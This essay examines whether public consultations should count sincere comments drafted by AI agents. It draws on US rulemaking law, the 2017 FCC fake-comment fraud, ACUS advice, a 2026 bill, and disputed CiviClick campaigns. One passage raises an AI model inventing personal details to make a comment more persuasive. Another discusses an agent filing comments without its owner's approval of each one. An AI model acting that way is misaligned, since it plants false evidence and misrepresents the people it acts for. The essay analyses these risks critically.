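# Should public consultations count sincere comments drafted by AI agents?

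## What consultations are for, and what it means for an agent to draft a response

In a public consultation, a public body asks people for their views before it makes a decision, but remains free to decide against them. Governments consult on matters such as regulations, local taxes and school closures, and mostly ask for written responses. Until recently, people who responded wrote the text themselves, signed one that an organisation had supplied, or got somebody else to write it. They can now also use AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that can carry out tasks with some autonomy, such as researching, writing and submitting a text. Some uses amount to little more than correcting a person's spelling, while others are closer to authorising an agent that knows little about the person to act on their behalf. Whether officials should treat the resulting responses as public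 input depends a good deal on what they wanted from the public.

### How a consultation differs from a vote

A vote turns preferences into a decision by a rule that everyone knows in advance. A consultation has no such rule and no electoral roll. Anyone may respond, but most people don't, and those who do are self-selected. *Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (Farina, Newhart and Heidt, 2013) adds that voters don't have to give reasons, and that an election result stands even when many voters were badly informed, as long as eligible people cast their ballots freely. A regulation's legitimacy comes from a reasoning process that outsiders can inspect, so a preference given without reasons contributes much less.

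In the US, federal agencies consult the public on proposed rules through a procedure called notice-and-comment. Suppose an agency wants a drawbridge to stay closed to boats from 7 until 9 on weekday mornings so that commuters can cross. The agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with its reasons and legal authority, and sets a period for comments, usually 30 to 60 days. Anyone can comment on any part of the proposal. The comments go into the docket, the public file for that rulemaking. The agency must then answer the significant objections, and when it publishes the final rule it must explain why it rejected the alternatives. It may change the hours, drop the idea, or keep the rule as proposed. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the agency may not base the final rule on the number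 of comments for and against it. The Environmental Protection Agency advises commenters that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters.

Participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on which ones to fund with part of a public budget, is much closer to an election.

### What officials can get from the responses

Judges have had to decide what consultation is for in order to tell a fair one from a sham. In *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), a UK Supreme Court case about how a London council had consulted residents on cuts to their tax relief, Lord Wilson gave three purposes. Consultation tends to produce better decisions, because the decision-maker receives the relevant information and tests it. It spares people the sense of injustice they would feel if nobody had asked them. It also reflects the democratic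 principle. Lord Reed agreed with the result but put less weight on fairness, holding that the purpose of this particular duty was public participation in the council's decision. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit gave an overlapping list in *United Mine Workers of America v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (2005). Notice of a proposed rule exposes it to diverse comment, treats the affected parties fairly, and lets them put evidence on the record for a court to review later.

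For officials, consultation responses can provide information they lack and a way to give the people a decision affects a fair hearing. Responses may also give some indication of how many people care and how strongly, though scholars dispute its value. AI drafting affects each of these functions differently.

One purpose of a consultation is to gather information the agency lacks. The agency has traffic counts for the bridge, but it may not know that the hospital on the far bank changes shifts at 7:00 and that nurses cross at 6:40, when the bridge is often up. One of those nurses, Ana, favours the rule but thinks the closed hours should start at 6:30, and her comment can explain why. EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, a guide for commenters, reports that agencies respond particularly to new data and analysis, and can answer a comment that offers no evidence or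 rationale with a simple statement of disagreement.

Help with drafting looks like a clear gain. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes an official AI interface that would explain a rule to someone like Ana, ask how it affects her, what evidence she has and what she would prefer, and then help her frame the comment in terms the agency must address. He concedes that such a system might force varied concerns into ready-made categories. Still, an argument's merit doesn't depend on who typed it. If an agent finds an arithmetic error in the traffic forecast, the forecast contains that error whether or not a person noticed it.

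Testimony, by contrast, is evidence only if it is true. A nurse's statement that "I was late for my shift four times last month" counts only if she exists and was late. The legal scholar Nina Mendelson (2021) points out in *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* that who a commenter is can matter to the agency, as when someone who uses a prosthetic leg comments on a disability rule. So a model that invents a personal detail to make a letter more persuasive adds false evidence to the record, which clumsy prose does not.

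Officials owe a hearing to a person, and who worded the comment matters less than one might expect. Lord Wilson endorsed four tests of a fair consultation. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously take what they say into account. All four are duties on the authority, and none concerns who writes the response. Ana gets her hearing if she knows what was submitted in her name and the agency deals with it, even if she didn't choose the words. If a system filed a comment for her that she never knew about, the agency might well find out something true about the bridge, but it would be odd to say that it had heard Ana. Mendelson thinks agencies should answer comments that express views, even briefly, to show people that somebody listened. An answer can do that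 only if there is a person to receive it.

Scholars agree that public comments are not a vote, but disagree about how much their number should matter. In *Should Mass Comments Count?*, Mendelson (2012) argued that large volumes could prompt an agency to think harder, since many rules depend on value judgements that it ought to make in a democratically responsive way. Her later essay adds that a large number of comments can alert officials to a perspective they had missed, a pocket of resistance, or a widespread misunderstanding. *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (2021), in The Regulatory Review, questions what the ten-thousandth copy of a comment adds if agencies read comments rather than count them.

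Farina and colleagues take the sceptical side, and they have a theory of why. They sort preferences by the information and thought behind them:

- *spontaneous* preferences, which a person gives off the top of her head;
- *group-framed* preferences, which rest on what an organisation she identifies with has told her;
- *informed* preferences, which she forms after attending to reasonably balanced facts and arguments;
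- *adaptive* preferences, which are informed ones that she has adjusted to what is workable and to other people's claims.

Elections accept all four kinds of preference. Mass comment campaigns, which organise many people to send identical or similar texts, rely on the group-framed kind. Farina and colleagues think that is not enough for rulemaking, even when the rule involves many value choices. As a compromise, Caputo suggests that agencies count form letters as a sign of how widely people care about an issue, without treating each one as independent technical evidence.

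AI drafting damages this last use of comments most. The number of comments was only ever a rough sign of concern, and it worked, to the extent it did, because responding took some effort. Someone who spent an evening writing to an agency about a bridge presumably cared about the bridge. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) observe in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that agents make it easier to submit things to government. They welcome the improved access but warn that the resulting surges could strain unprepared services. When a thorough letter takes a minute, its thoroughness is no longer a sign that the sender cares, and a thousand differently worded letters no longer suggest that a thousand people each thought about the issue.

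Language models also make the typology harder to apply. Farina and colleagues could assume that a reader would usually recognise a top-of-the-head preference, because the people who hold one can say little to justify it. A language model can write the justification for them, so a top-of-the-head preference may now look exactly like an informed one when it reaches the agency. But Ana might also spend twenty minutes with an agent that explains the proposal and the boat owners' objections, and come away with an informed preference that she didn't have before. The finished text may not show which of these happened.

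### From a form letter to a proxy

"Written with AI" covers very different things, and it is easiest to see how different if the person and the rule stay fixed.

Ana could submit someone else's wording without using AI, by adding her name to a letter supporting the bridge rule that a motorists' club emails to its members. The letter leaves out her point about 6:30. Mendelson sees borrowed language as no reason to dismiss a comment, because companies and well-funded groups pay professionals to draft theirs. What matters to her is that the comment communicates the individual's views. Anyone who would accept Ana's signature on the club's letter needs a reason other than borrowed wording to reject a letter that an agent wrote for her.

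Next, Ana writes four sentences of her own and asks an AI model to correct the spelling. Hardly anyone would object, but the model may also soften her wording, changing "I'm fed up with that bridge" to "I am concerned about the bridge".

Or she describes her mornings to an agent. It asks what time she crosses and what she would change, then writes a page. She reads it, strikes out a sentence about ambulances, which she knows nothing about, and approves the rest. The text is agent-drafted input, meaning an AI agent produced all or most of the wording, but the facts and the request came from her. A union official who interviewed her and wrote the letter would have done much the same job.

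Now suppose she types only "write a comment supporting the bridge rule". The model returns six paragraphs on congestion, fuel and regional productivity, which she skims and sends. Ana does support the rule, so the comment is accurate on the main point. But the model supplied the reasons, and she now appears to support the 7 o'clock start, the one thing she would have changed. She approved this text, as she approved the page about her mornings, but this approval is much weaker evidence of what she thinks.

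The change is larger when Ana never sees the text. Months ago she told an agent to watch for proposals that affect her commute and to comment on her behalf. Schmitz and colleagues list continuous monitoring, with alerts, among the things agents can do for people who may be missing out on public services, and filing a comment would be a small extension of that. Ana has approved a general instruction but not this comment, and she may not know that the agency has proposed anything. (If the agent sent her a draft and waited for a yes, she would be approving a text again.) An agent that files without asking her is already an AI proxy, a system that states a person's preferences or votes for her without her approving each choice.

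A proxy at the far end infers views Ana never stated. It has her location history and old messages, and it concludes that she wants fewer bridge openings because she drives across at 6:40 every morning. It could easily be right, but it could also have missed that her brother runs a charter boat, which might make her want more. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites research on delegating deliberation to such proxies and on personalised agents that attend meetings when their owner can't.

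### Three questions about any submission

Three questions help distinguish these cases: whether a person approved the submission, whether the text matches what that person thinks, and what we can infer from the number of such submissions.

They need separate answers because the evidence for one is often useless for the others. A confirmation email could show that Ana approved the six paragraphs, but somebody would have to ask her to find out whether she cares about regional productivity. A text or vote that AI produces has *fidelity* to the degree that it matches what the person thinks. Even if a thousand residents had each approved a perfectly faithful comment, the comments would be a poor guide to what the town wants, because those residents had selected themselves or been selected by a motorists' club. Arguments about AI in consultations tend to confuse the three questions. An official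 notices machine-made phrasing and concludes that no one is behind the comment, or a campaigner produces a list of real names and concludes that the comments represent public opinion.

*Sincere input* is a submission sent with the knowledge and approval of a real person who holds the view it states, whoever or whatever wrote it. Ana's signature on the club letter and the page about her mornings are both sincere. The six paragraphs are sincere as support for the rule, but low in fidelity on nearly everything else. A letter that a neighbour writes by hand and files in Ana's name without telling her is not sincere, even if she would have agreed with every word. The comment under standing instructions is harder to classify, because Ana knows in general that her agent comments for her but does not know about this comment. On a strict reading it falls outside the definition, and the proxy's guess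 about her views certainly does.

Existing legal categories divide comments differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* and its successor, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), are meant to help agencies manage "mass" and "computer-generated" comments, and official US advice on problem comments uses similar labels. In the ordinary sense, "computer-generated" describes both the page that Ana dictated and approved and a comment that a bot files under a dead man's name. The 2024 bill's sponsor had a narrower concern. Government Executive's *House bill targets AI-generated comments in rulemaking* (2024) reported that he wanted assurance that every electronic comment comes from a real person, and that the bill was not meant to block text from language models.

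"Mass" also covers both a thousand members who read the club's letter and agreed with it, and a thousand names copied from a list. The closest category is the falsely attributed comment, filed in the name of someone who did not submit it. Herz, in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, distinguishes form letters from comments that bots submit using invented names, or the names of real people who had no connection to them. No comment of that last sort can be sincere, and a person can produce one without AI by taking a name from a phone book.

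## The 2017 net neutrality comments and the official advice that followed

The best-known case of falsely attributed comments dates from 2017, several years before most people could use a language model to write a letter. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications in the US, had adopted net neutrality rules in 2015 that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular content and from charging for faster delivery. In 2017, under a new president, the FCC proposed to repeal the rules and asked the public for comments. It received more than 22 million, a record. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, investigated the comments and concluded in a May 2021 report, *Fake Comments*, that nearly 18 million were fake.

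### Who filed the fakes, and how

A little under half of the fake comments supported repeal. They came from a campaign by Broadband for America, an industry group whose website listed AT&T and Comcast as members. Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021), an Associated Press story on the findings, puts the cost at $4.2 million for more than 8.5 million comments, or about 50 cents each. The organisers wanted to give Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. In an email quoted by the legal news site Law&Crime, an industry executive wrote of wanting Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

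The industry's money went to marketing firms called lead generators, which collect people's contact details and sell them. The firms were supposed to ask people to join the campaign against net neutrality and file a comment in the name of everyone who agreed, but nearly every firm that took on this work made up the responses, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The main method for asking was co-registration, in which a website offers visitors a reward for their details and puts another request beside the offer. The rewards in this campaign ranged from discounted children's films to free trials of male enhancement products.

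BuzzFeed News, in *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, described how one of these firms did it. The work passed from Broadband for America to a political consultancy, then to a second company, and then to a small advertising firm in California, which BuzzFeed News identified as LCX Digital. LCX claimed that its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but none of them had agreed to anything. It had copied about 1.4 million of the names from records stolen in a data breach and dumped online, and reused most of the rest from an earlier FCC proceeding. One of the industry campaign's comments carried the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier.

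The remaining fake comments opposed repeal. A 19-year-old college student filed 7.7 million comments, using software that made up the names. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million, many of which gave addresses outside the US. The Federalist Society's *Deceased Commenters and Other Problems* puts the total at more than 9.3 million, so slightly more fake comments opposed repeal than supported it.

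James settled with six of the lead generators. In 2021 Fluent, which was responsible for about 4.8 million comments, agreed to pay $3.7 million. Opt-Intelligence agreed to pay $550,000 and React2Media $150,000 the same year. In 2023 LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay a combined $615,000. Lead generators had supplied other campaigns too. LCX had made up the responses behind about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal office that manages offshore energy.

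James's office had no evidence that the companies that paid for the campaign, or their lobbying firm, knew directly of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. But it criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and for hiding the industry's part in the campaign.

None of this required a language model, and the wording of the comments did not make them fraudulent. If LCX had really obtained 1.5 million people's consent, the FCC would have received similar text under similar names, and James would have had no fraud to pursue. The industry's commenters mostly existed but had not agreed, while the student's did not exist. In both cases, the answer to the first of the three questions, whether a person approved the submission, was no.

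Even honest co-registration would have produced rather weak approval. Someone who ticks a box to get a cheap film ticket has agreed to something, but may have no idea what the FCC is proposing. Ana is in much the same position when she tells an agent to comment on whatever affects her commute.

### Real form letters in the same docket

James did not call the other four million or so comments fake, but at least two and a half million of them must have shared their wording with other comments. Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues (2022) report in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* that only about 6% of the comments in the docket were unique. That makes about 1.5 million unique comments, even if we include the three million that arrived after the deadline. Presumably most of the copies that James did not call fake were ordinary form letters, which real people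 had agreed to send.

An official looking at the docket would have found it hard to tell fraudulent comments from genuine ones. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second. Fraud could explain this, but so could an advocacy group uploading all its members' letters at once. Identical text doesn't prove fraud either, because form letters are meant to be identical. A consultancy found that about a third of the comments came from temporary or disposable email domains, which is better evidence of fraud, though some real people use such addresses to avoid spam.

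Advocates worried that officials would respond to the fraud by discounting genuine comments too. Free Press, a group that supports net neutrality, urged agencies not to treat comments from the public like fraudulent ones. According to Nextgov's *Fighting bots and comment spam* (2020), the political scientist Steven Balla, first author of the 2022 article, argued at a government event the year before James reported that most mass comment campaigns come from legitimate advocacy groups.

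### The advice from the Administrative Conference

In June 2021, a month after James published her findings, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted advice on the problem. ACUS is a federal body that studies how agencies work and suggests improvements. Its recommendations are not binding, as it says in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), so each agency decides whether to follow them. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) divides the comments that cause trouble into three categories:

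| Category | What it covers | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Comments that the public submits in large volumes, including organised sets of identical or nearly identical ones | Use software to group duplicates; accept one comment with many signatures; post a single example if that helps readers, but include every copy in the reported total |
| Computer-generated | Comments whose substantive content came from software and not from humans | Flag them or store them separately where feasible; use a test such as reCAPTCHA to check that a human is commenting |
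| Falsely attributed | Comments under the names of people who did not submit them | Let those people report the comments, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to remove or anonymise them |

ACUS covered the three types of comment in one document because they cause similar administrative problems, but it warned agencies against treating them alike. Mass comments are mainly a problem of volume, while computer-generated and falsely attributed comments can mislead an agency, especially when they claim first-hand knowledge.

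ACUS does not tell agencies to ignore computer-generated or falsely attributed comments. An agency may even rely on one, as long as it discloses this when it publishes the final rule. This makes sense if the agency is looking for information, since a correct analysis of broadband prices is still correct if someone submits it under a stolen name.

The advice on false attribution would have helped only a little in 2017. It relies on people finding comments filed in their names, and most people have no reason to search an FCC docket. The student's 7.7 million commenters were invented, so there was nobody to complain about those comments being falsely attributed to them.

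ACUS defines computer-generated comments by who produced the content, but it recommends a test of who is submitting them, such as reCAPTCHA. In 2021 there was less reason to separate the two. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), the report that Balla and six co-authors wrote for ACUS, describes algorithms that remove the need for humans to write comments and to submit them. Now a person can easily submit a comment that software wrote, or have software submit a comment that the person wrote. Ana would pass the reCAPTCHA if she sent six paragraphs that she had barely read, but an agent filing a page that she had dictated, corrected and approved is supposed to fail it.

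Her two comments also fare differently under ACUS's definition. The dictated page is probably not computer-generated because its facts came from Ana, although software produced nearly all the wording. The six-paragraph comment probably is computer-generated, since she supplied only the conclusion. An agency that followed the advice and identified that comment would flag it or store it separately, even though Ana supports the rule. ACUS admits that agencies may struggle to tell such comments from human ones.

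ACUS also raised a legal doubt, because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs notice-and-comment, gives the right to comment to "interested persons", and a program is not a person. Ana, however, is a person affected by the rule. If she adopts a text as her own, it is hard to see why she should lose that right because software drafted it, any more than if a lawyer had. The doubt is much stronger when nobody has approved the comment.

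ACUS did not advise agencies to make commenters prove who they are. It distinguished a reCAPTCHA, which only tries to establish that some human is present, from technology that forces people to prove their identity, and it left agencies to adapt its advice to their own needs. In Nextgov's *Spamming democracy* (2023), Bridget Dooling, one of Balla's co-authors, said that some people would not comment if agencies required proof of identity. She wondered whether having your name on a comment you never sent was a serious enough harm to justify that.

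James's own proposals fit the 2017 fraud better. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reported that she wanted agencies to block unauthorised bulk submissions and to hold advocacy groups and their vendors responsible for the comments they file on other people's behalf. She also wanted advocacy groups to confirm that those people had consented. A test on the comment form might have slowed the student down, but a firm with a list of invented consents could easily have had a person upload it.

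Balla and colleagues concluded that the three kinds of comment did "not represent a crisis for the regulatory state at this time". They knew of no evidence that such comments had done widespread substantive harm, either in particular rulemakings or to the system as a whole, and they recommended a mixture of simple and more technical measures to reduce the problems the comments caused. Their article puts the number of comments under false identities in the net neutrality docket at 9.3 million, which is James's figure for the anti-repeal side alone, so it understates the fraud by almost half. Their conclusion doesn't depend on that number. It rests partly on interviews conducted in 2020 with officials from four agencies and from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's shared commenting website. Because of their date, the interviews provide little evidence about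 agencies that receive large numbers of comments from language models.

### Should the number of comments matter?

ACUS said that its recommendation did not address the most contentious question, which was how much weight, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments on one side. Three of its senior fellows discussed it in statements that ACUS published with the recommendation.

Richard Pierce thought that the number of comments should carry no weight. In his statement, he blamed all three kinds of problem comment on the "widespread but mistaken public belief" that rulemaking is a plebiscite. He argued that a rule has to rest on evidence, and that a comment merely announcing support or opposition contains none. He also argued that the number of comments cannot reliably measure public opinion, and said that every scholar who had studied the question agreed. He expected the problem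 to get worse as long as people saw rulemaking as a plebiscite, with each side filing more comments in the next net neutrality proceeding and companies with money at stake in other rules copying them.

Randolph May, who had commented in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, agreed. He said that the flood of comments often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system, and that it became nearly impossible to search for comments that might contain useful data. He also thought it obvious that both sides had expected the comment totals to affect the outcome, since otherwise they would not have spent so much.

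The industry's emails partly support him. Its executives thought the number was worth paying for. But the word "cover" suggests they wanted to give Pai something to point to when he defended a decision he already favoured, rather than to change his mind. Millions of comments could be useful for that purpose even if nobody at the FCC learned anything from them.

Nina Mendelson, whose defence of mass comments came up earlier, replied that ordinary people's views can be relevant without being votes. She points to the Administrative Procedure Act, which invites "data, views, or arguments". Whether a view is relevant depends on what the agency has to decide. Public affection for a species has no direct bearing on whether it is endangered. But when the Bureau of Land Management decides how to use public land, it must balance recreation and scenery against mining and timber. It therefore needs to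 know how much people value the scenery, and the people who go there may be the best source.

Public resistance to a rule can also be relevant. In the early 2000s the Coast Guard created zones on the Great Lakes where it could practise with live ammunition, and eventually abandoned them. Mendelson argues that it would have discovered the strength of public opposition sooner if it had seriously asked for comments. She suggests that agencies treat a large volume of comments as a "yellow flag", a reason to contact the communities concerned and find out what people object to and how strongly.

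Mendelson and Pierce disagree less than they seem to. Both reject the plebiscite, and Mendelson accepts that commenters may not be representative. Pierce's point about reliability is a strong objection to treating a comment total as an opinion poll. It is a weaker objection to Mendelson's yellow flag, because a warning can be wrong fairly often and still be worth checking. The better objection to Mendelson is that checking takes staff time and an agency learns nothing new from some warnings. The net neutrality comments were an example, since the FCC already knew that people disagreed bitterly about the issue, and the fakes had inflated both sides.

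Her reply to Pierce on fairness is stronger. Companies can pay for data, lawyers and meetings with officials, and studies consistently find that they have outsized influence on the comment process. Agencies make this worse if they disregard everything except polished evidence. Pierce would rather help a rule's intended beneficiaries submit better evidence. AI drafting might suit both her and Pierce, since it gives Ana some of the help a trucking company gets from its lawyers.

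In practice, agencies seem closer to Pierce's view. Balla told Nextgov that they judge comments by their substance, not by who wrote them. The EPA often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, which suggests that it doesn't give each copy separate weight. The public may see it differently. Introducing a panel on the subject, the Federalist Society described a disconnect between people who tend to think of commenting as voting and regulators who value comments only for technical information.

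On Pierce's view, a sincere comment written by AI is worth as much as the evidence in it. In her dictated page, Ana tells the agency that nurses cross at 6:40, which it may not have known. Her six generic paragraphs probably add nothing, but neither would a handwritten note that said "I support this". If ten thousand of her neighbours send AI-written letters of support with no new facts, the agency learns no more than it would from one.

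AI does make this approach more laborious. Once a model has expanded a bare "yes" into an argument, officials can't set it aside at a glance, because courts require agencies to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue. A person or a program has to read each letter closely enough to tell whether it raises one. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024) warned that mass and computer-generated comments could make it harder for agencies to find unique information from people whom a rule affects.

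Mendelson has more reason to care about the sender. A view is useful to her only if somebody holds it, so an agency that follows her needs some assurance that Ana exists, approved the comment and agrees with it. If all three are true, AI drafting is no reason to discount Ana's view. Ten thousand such letters should still raise the yellow flag, because ten thousand people approved them. But because they take so little effort, the agency has more reason to follow up by talking to the senders.

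So neither view gives an agency grounds to discard a sincere comment because AI wrote it. They differ in how much the agency must know about the people behind the comments. If it only wants evidence, it mostly doesn't need identity checks, though it should verify any personal testimony it relies on. If it wants to draw conclusions from the number of comments, it needs to know that they came from distinct people who approved them, and it may have to accept the drawback Dooling identifies, which is losing some commenters.

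### The comment counter and the 2026 bill

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate a comment total on Regulations.gov, the shared website that GSA runs, without inventing any commenters. According to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026), a person who attached a file to a comment could say that it contained comments from more than one person and enter a number up to 999,999, which the site would add to the docket's total. Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, and the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

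The question on the form had a reasonable purpose, since ACUS had encouraged agencies to accept single comments with many signatures and to include every copy of a form letter in their totals. But the site counted whatever number people typed. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a federal grants proposal as a measure of public interest, when the docket contained about 165,000 posted comments. For an order about the maintenance of one aircraft model, the site listed 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that anyone had inflated that figure, but they could think of no other explanation.

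They also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules and found that the two numbers were close for most of them. A large gap can have an innocent explanation, since an agency may have posted one letter on behalf of thousands. GSA removed the question from the form on 4 September. Six days later it relabelled the total to make clear that it includes unpublished comments, but it did not correct the old totals.

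Congress has been considering whether to put some of ACUS's advice into law. The House passed the Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024 by voice vote without opposition, Government Executive reported, but it did not become law. The sponsor, Clay Higgins, introduced a new version in 2026. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), he said the effort had begun before AI, with repeated identical comments, many from false profiles. He also said he had changed the bill to meet the minority's concerns, but when the committee approved an amended text on 22 July by 24 votes to 19, every vote in favour came from a Republican and every vote against from a Democrat, according to the legislative tracker Legis1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists this vote as the bill's latest step.

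The committee's text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments and publish a policy on how they post and consider mass and computer-generated comments. The committee's text drops an option in Higgins's original 2026 version, which would have let an agency post one sample of a mass comment with a label giving the number of copies.

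The bill protects mass comments more than AI-written ones. It calls mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process" and provides that nothing in the bill affects how agencies consider them. It gives no such assurance for computer-generated comments, which it defines as those whose substance comes primarily from software, "including through the use of artificial intelligence". Each agency would set its own policy for these, following guidance from the White House budget office, so Ana's six paragraphs could get a full reading at one agency and little attention at another.

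The bill is also unclear about some fairly ordinary uses of AI. It defines mass comments as identical or "substantively identical", but that may or may not cover a thousand letters in which a model has worded the same request differently. It also doesn't define submission by a human being. If Ana presses the button herself, that presumably counts, even if she hasn't read the comment. If she reads and approves a page and then tells her AI agent to file it, an agency could reasonably decide either way.

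## Southern California's 2025 clean air vote and the letters sent through an AI platform

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules to encourage households to replace gas furnaces and water heaters with electric ones. Before the board voted on the rules in 2025, more than 20,000 emails opposing them arrived through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. The district later had to ask who had sent the emails, and some of the supposed senders have said they didn't write them.

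### The rules, the emails and the vote

The rules would have set manufacturers a target of making electric heat pumps 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, according to the energy reporter Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Households could still have bought gas heaters, probably at a higher price. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

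Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the email campaign. He is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, the gas utility that led the opposition. He has not said who paid for the campaign. He and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described their work in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Klink said he needed "real emails from real voters", quickly, on a highly technical subject. CiviClick contacted more than half a million people from its database. Halfway through, the district amended the rules, and its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version. The campaign started again and produced three times as many emails as in the first round. If the 20,000 emails cover both rounds, about 5,000 came from the first and 15,000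 from the second, and there could be as few as 15,000 senders because some people may have written twice.

It isn't clear what those people thought they were opposing. In the interview, Klink incorrectly said that one of the rules covered air conditioners. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), a post on a law-school blog, notes that SoCalGas and other opponents had wrongly called the rules a ban on gas appliances. If CiviClick's messages described the rules the same way, some people may have sincerely opposed a proposal the district hadn't made.

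On 6 June 2025, after about 250 people had joined its meeting in person or online, the board voted to send the proposals back to a committee. The Los Angeles Times published its investigation the following February. The newspaper acknowledged in the story, which GovTech reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, that it could not establish how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since told Takemura that the campaign used none, although he offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He boasted in the sponsored interview of "personalized 1-to-1 messages", but software can produce those without AI by rotating stock paragraphs. This is the best-known recent case of comments attributed to AI, but AI may not have written any of them.

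CiviClick also denies sending any email without consent. Klink says that the district had done a poor job of telling people what the rules would cost, and that he used the platform to inform them and make it easy to contact the board. If that is what happened, it was not improper.

### Where consent can fail

CiviClick and its competitors publish a good deal about how their products work, and there is room for error at every step.

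The client starts by recruiting supporters. In a guide, CiviClick advises organisations to build their lists "long before the vote", through what it calls lead generation. People may therefore join a list before there is any proposal to comment on. They may have agreed to hear from a group about energy prices without agreeing to write to a regulator.

When a vote approaches, the supporter visits a campaign page. CiviClick says in its profile on a software directory that participants review information about the policy and enter their contact details. But anyone with a list of names and addresses could enter those details, and the system would then hold a record of consent from a person who had never seen the page. A confirmation from the person's own phone or email account would make the record much stronger.

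The software may then vary the text. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article, describes how CiviClick's AI asks people questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and tailors an email to the answers. That resembles Ana's dictated page about the bridge, and the result could be sincere. Futurism found that CiviClick also advertises "auto-randomizing" text with unlimited subject lines and message bodies. OneClickPolitics, a rival, sells a similar "message rotator", described in *Comprehensive digital advocacy solutions*. If a supporter reads one version and the software sends another, she has not approved what the agency receives. Rotation also makes it harder for software to group identical letters, a process called de-duplication.

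CiviClick's *Post-Action Follow-Up That Moves Votes, Cadence, Personalization, Metrics* (2026) tells clients not to include "any data the advocate did not provide", a sensible guard against invented testimony.

Finally, the platform sends the email. The district received several messages that appeared to come from different people but were sent from a single CiviClick address. A legitimate service could work that way, but an official who replies may not reach the person whose name is at the bottom. In the second round, approval of an email about the original rules doesn't extend to one about the amended rules. Klink did not say in the interview whether people who had taken part in the first round approved a new text.

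Consent may have failed at the recruitment stage in Forsyth County, North Carolina, where officials received emails through CiviClick in 2025. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that, by one commissioner's count, 1,000 to 1,500 messages arrived in support of the company Williams's expansion of the Transco gas pipeline. Two commissioners replied to some of the senders, who said they had not sent anything. The board's chairman said some of them "didn't know who Transco was."

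Williams gave two accounts of how this had happened. A corporate representative said that residents sent the emails themselves from a web page, after they had a chance to check the draft. But Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for the company, told the commissioners that outside groups had contacted the residents on its behalf. Asked whether the senders had opted in to this particular message, he said that they did so "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". If so, their approval was no more specific than Ana's standing instruction to her agent.

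Clevinger told Soraghan that "CiviClick does not run campaigns for anyone" and that it was only a conduit. In the sponsored interview about California, he had said that his firm "conducted aggressive omni-channel outreach" to half a million people. The two campaigns may have worked differently, but his general statement can't be right. The contradiction matters because a firm that recruits the senders can know what they agreed to.

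The San Francisco Bay Area's air district was considering rules to phase out gas water heaters. A coalition organised by the Bay Area Council, a business group, sent emails about the rules through Speak4, a platform that also advertises AI. The San Francisco Chronicle, in *‘This was forged’*, reported on residents who denied sending the emails, and Takemura puts their number at ten. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that at least 85 emails came through the platform and treats them all as fake, which the ten denials alone don't establish. She also found that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. But the Chronicle had exposed the emails in March, before that quarter began, and the Council did not answer questions about the payment's purpose, so the payment doesn't show that Chevron financed the emails.

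### What five replies can prove

The South Coast district also had doubts about the emails. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his staff had drafted. The district contacted 172 of the listed senders to ask whether they had written the emails or authorised someone else to write for them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent an email and three said they knew nothing about the emails sent in their names.

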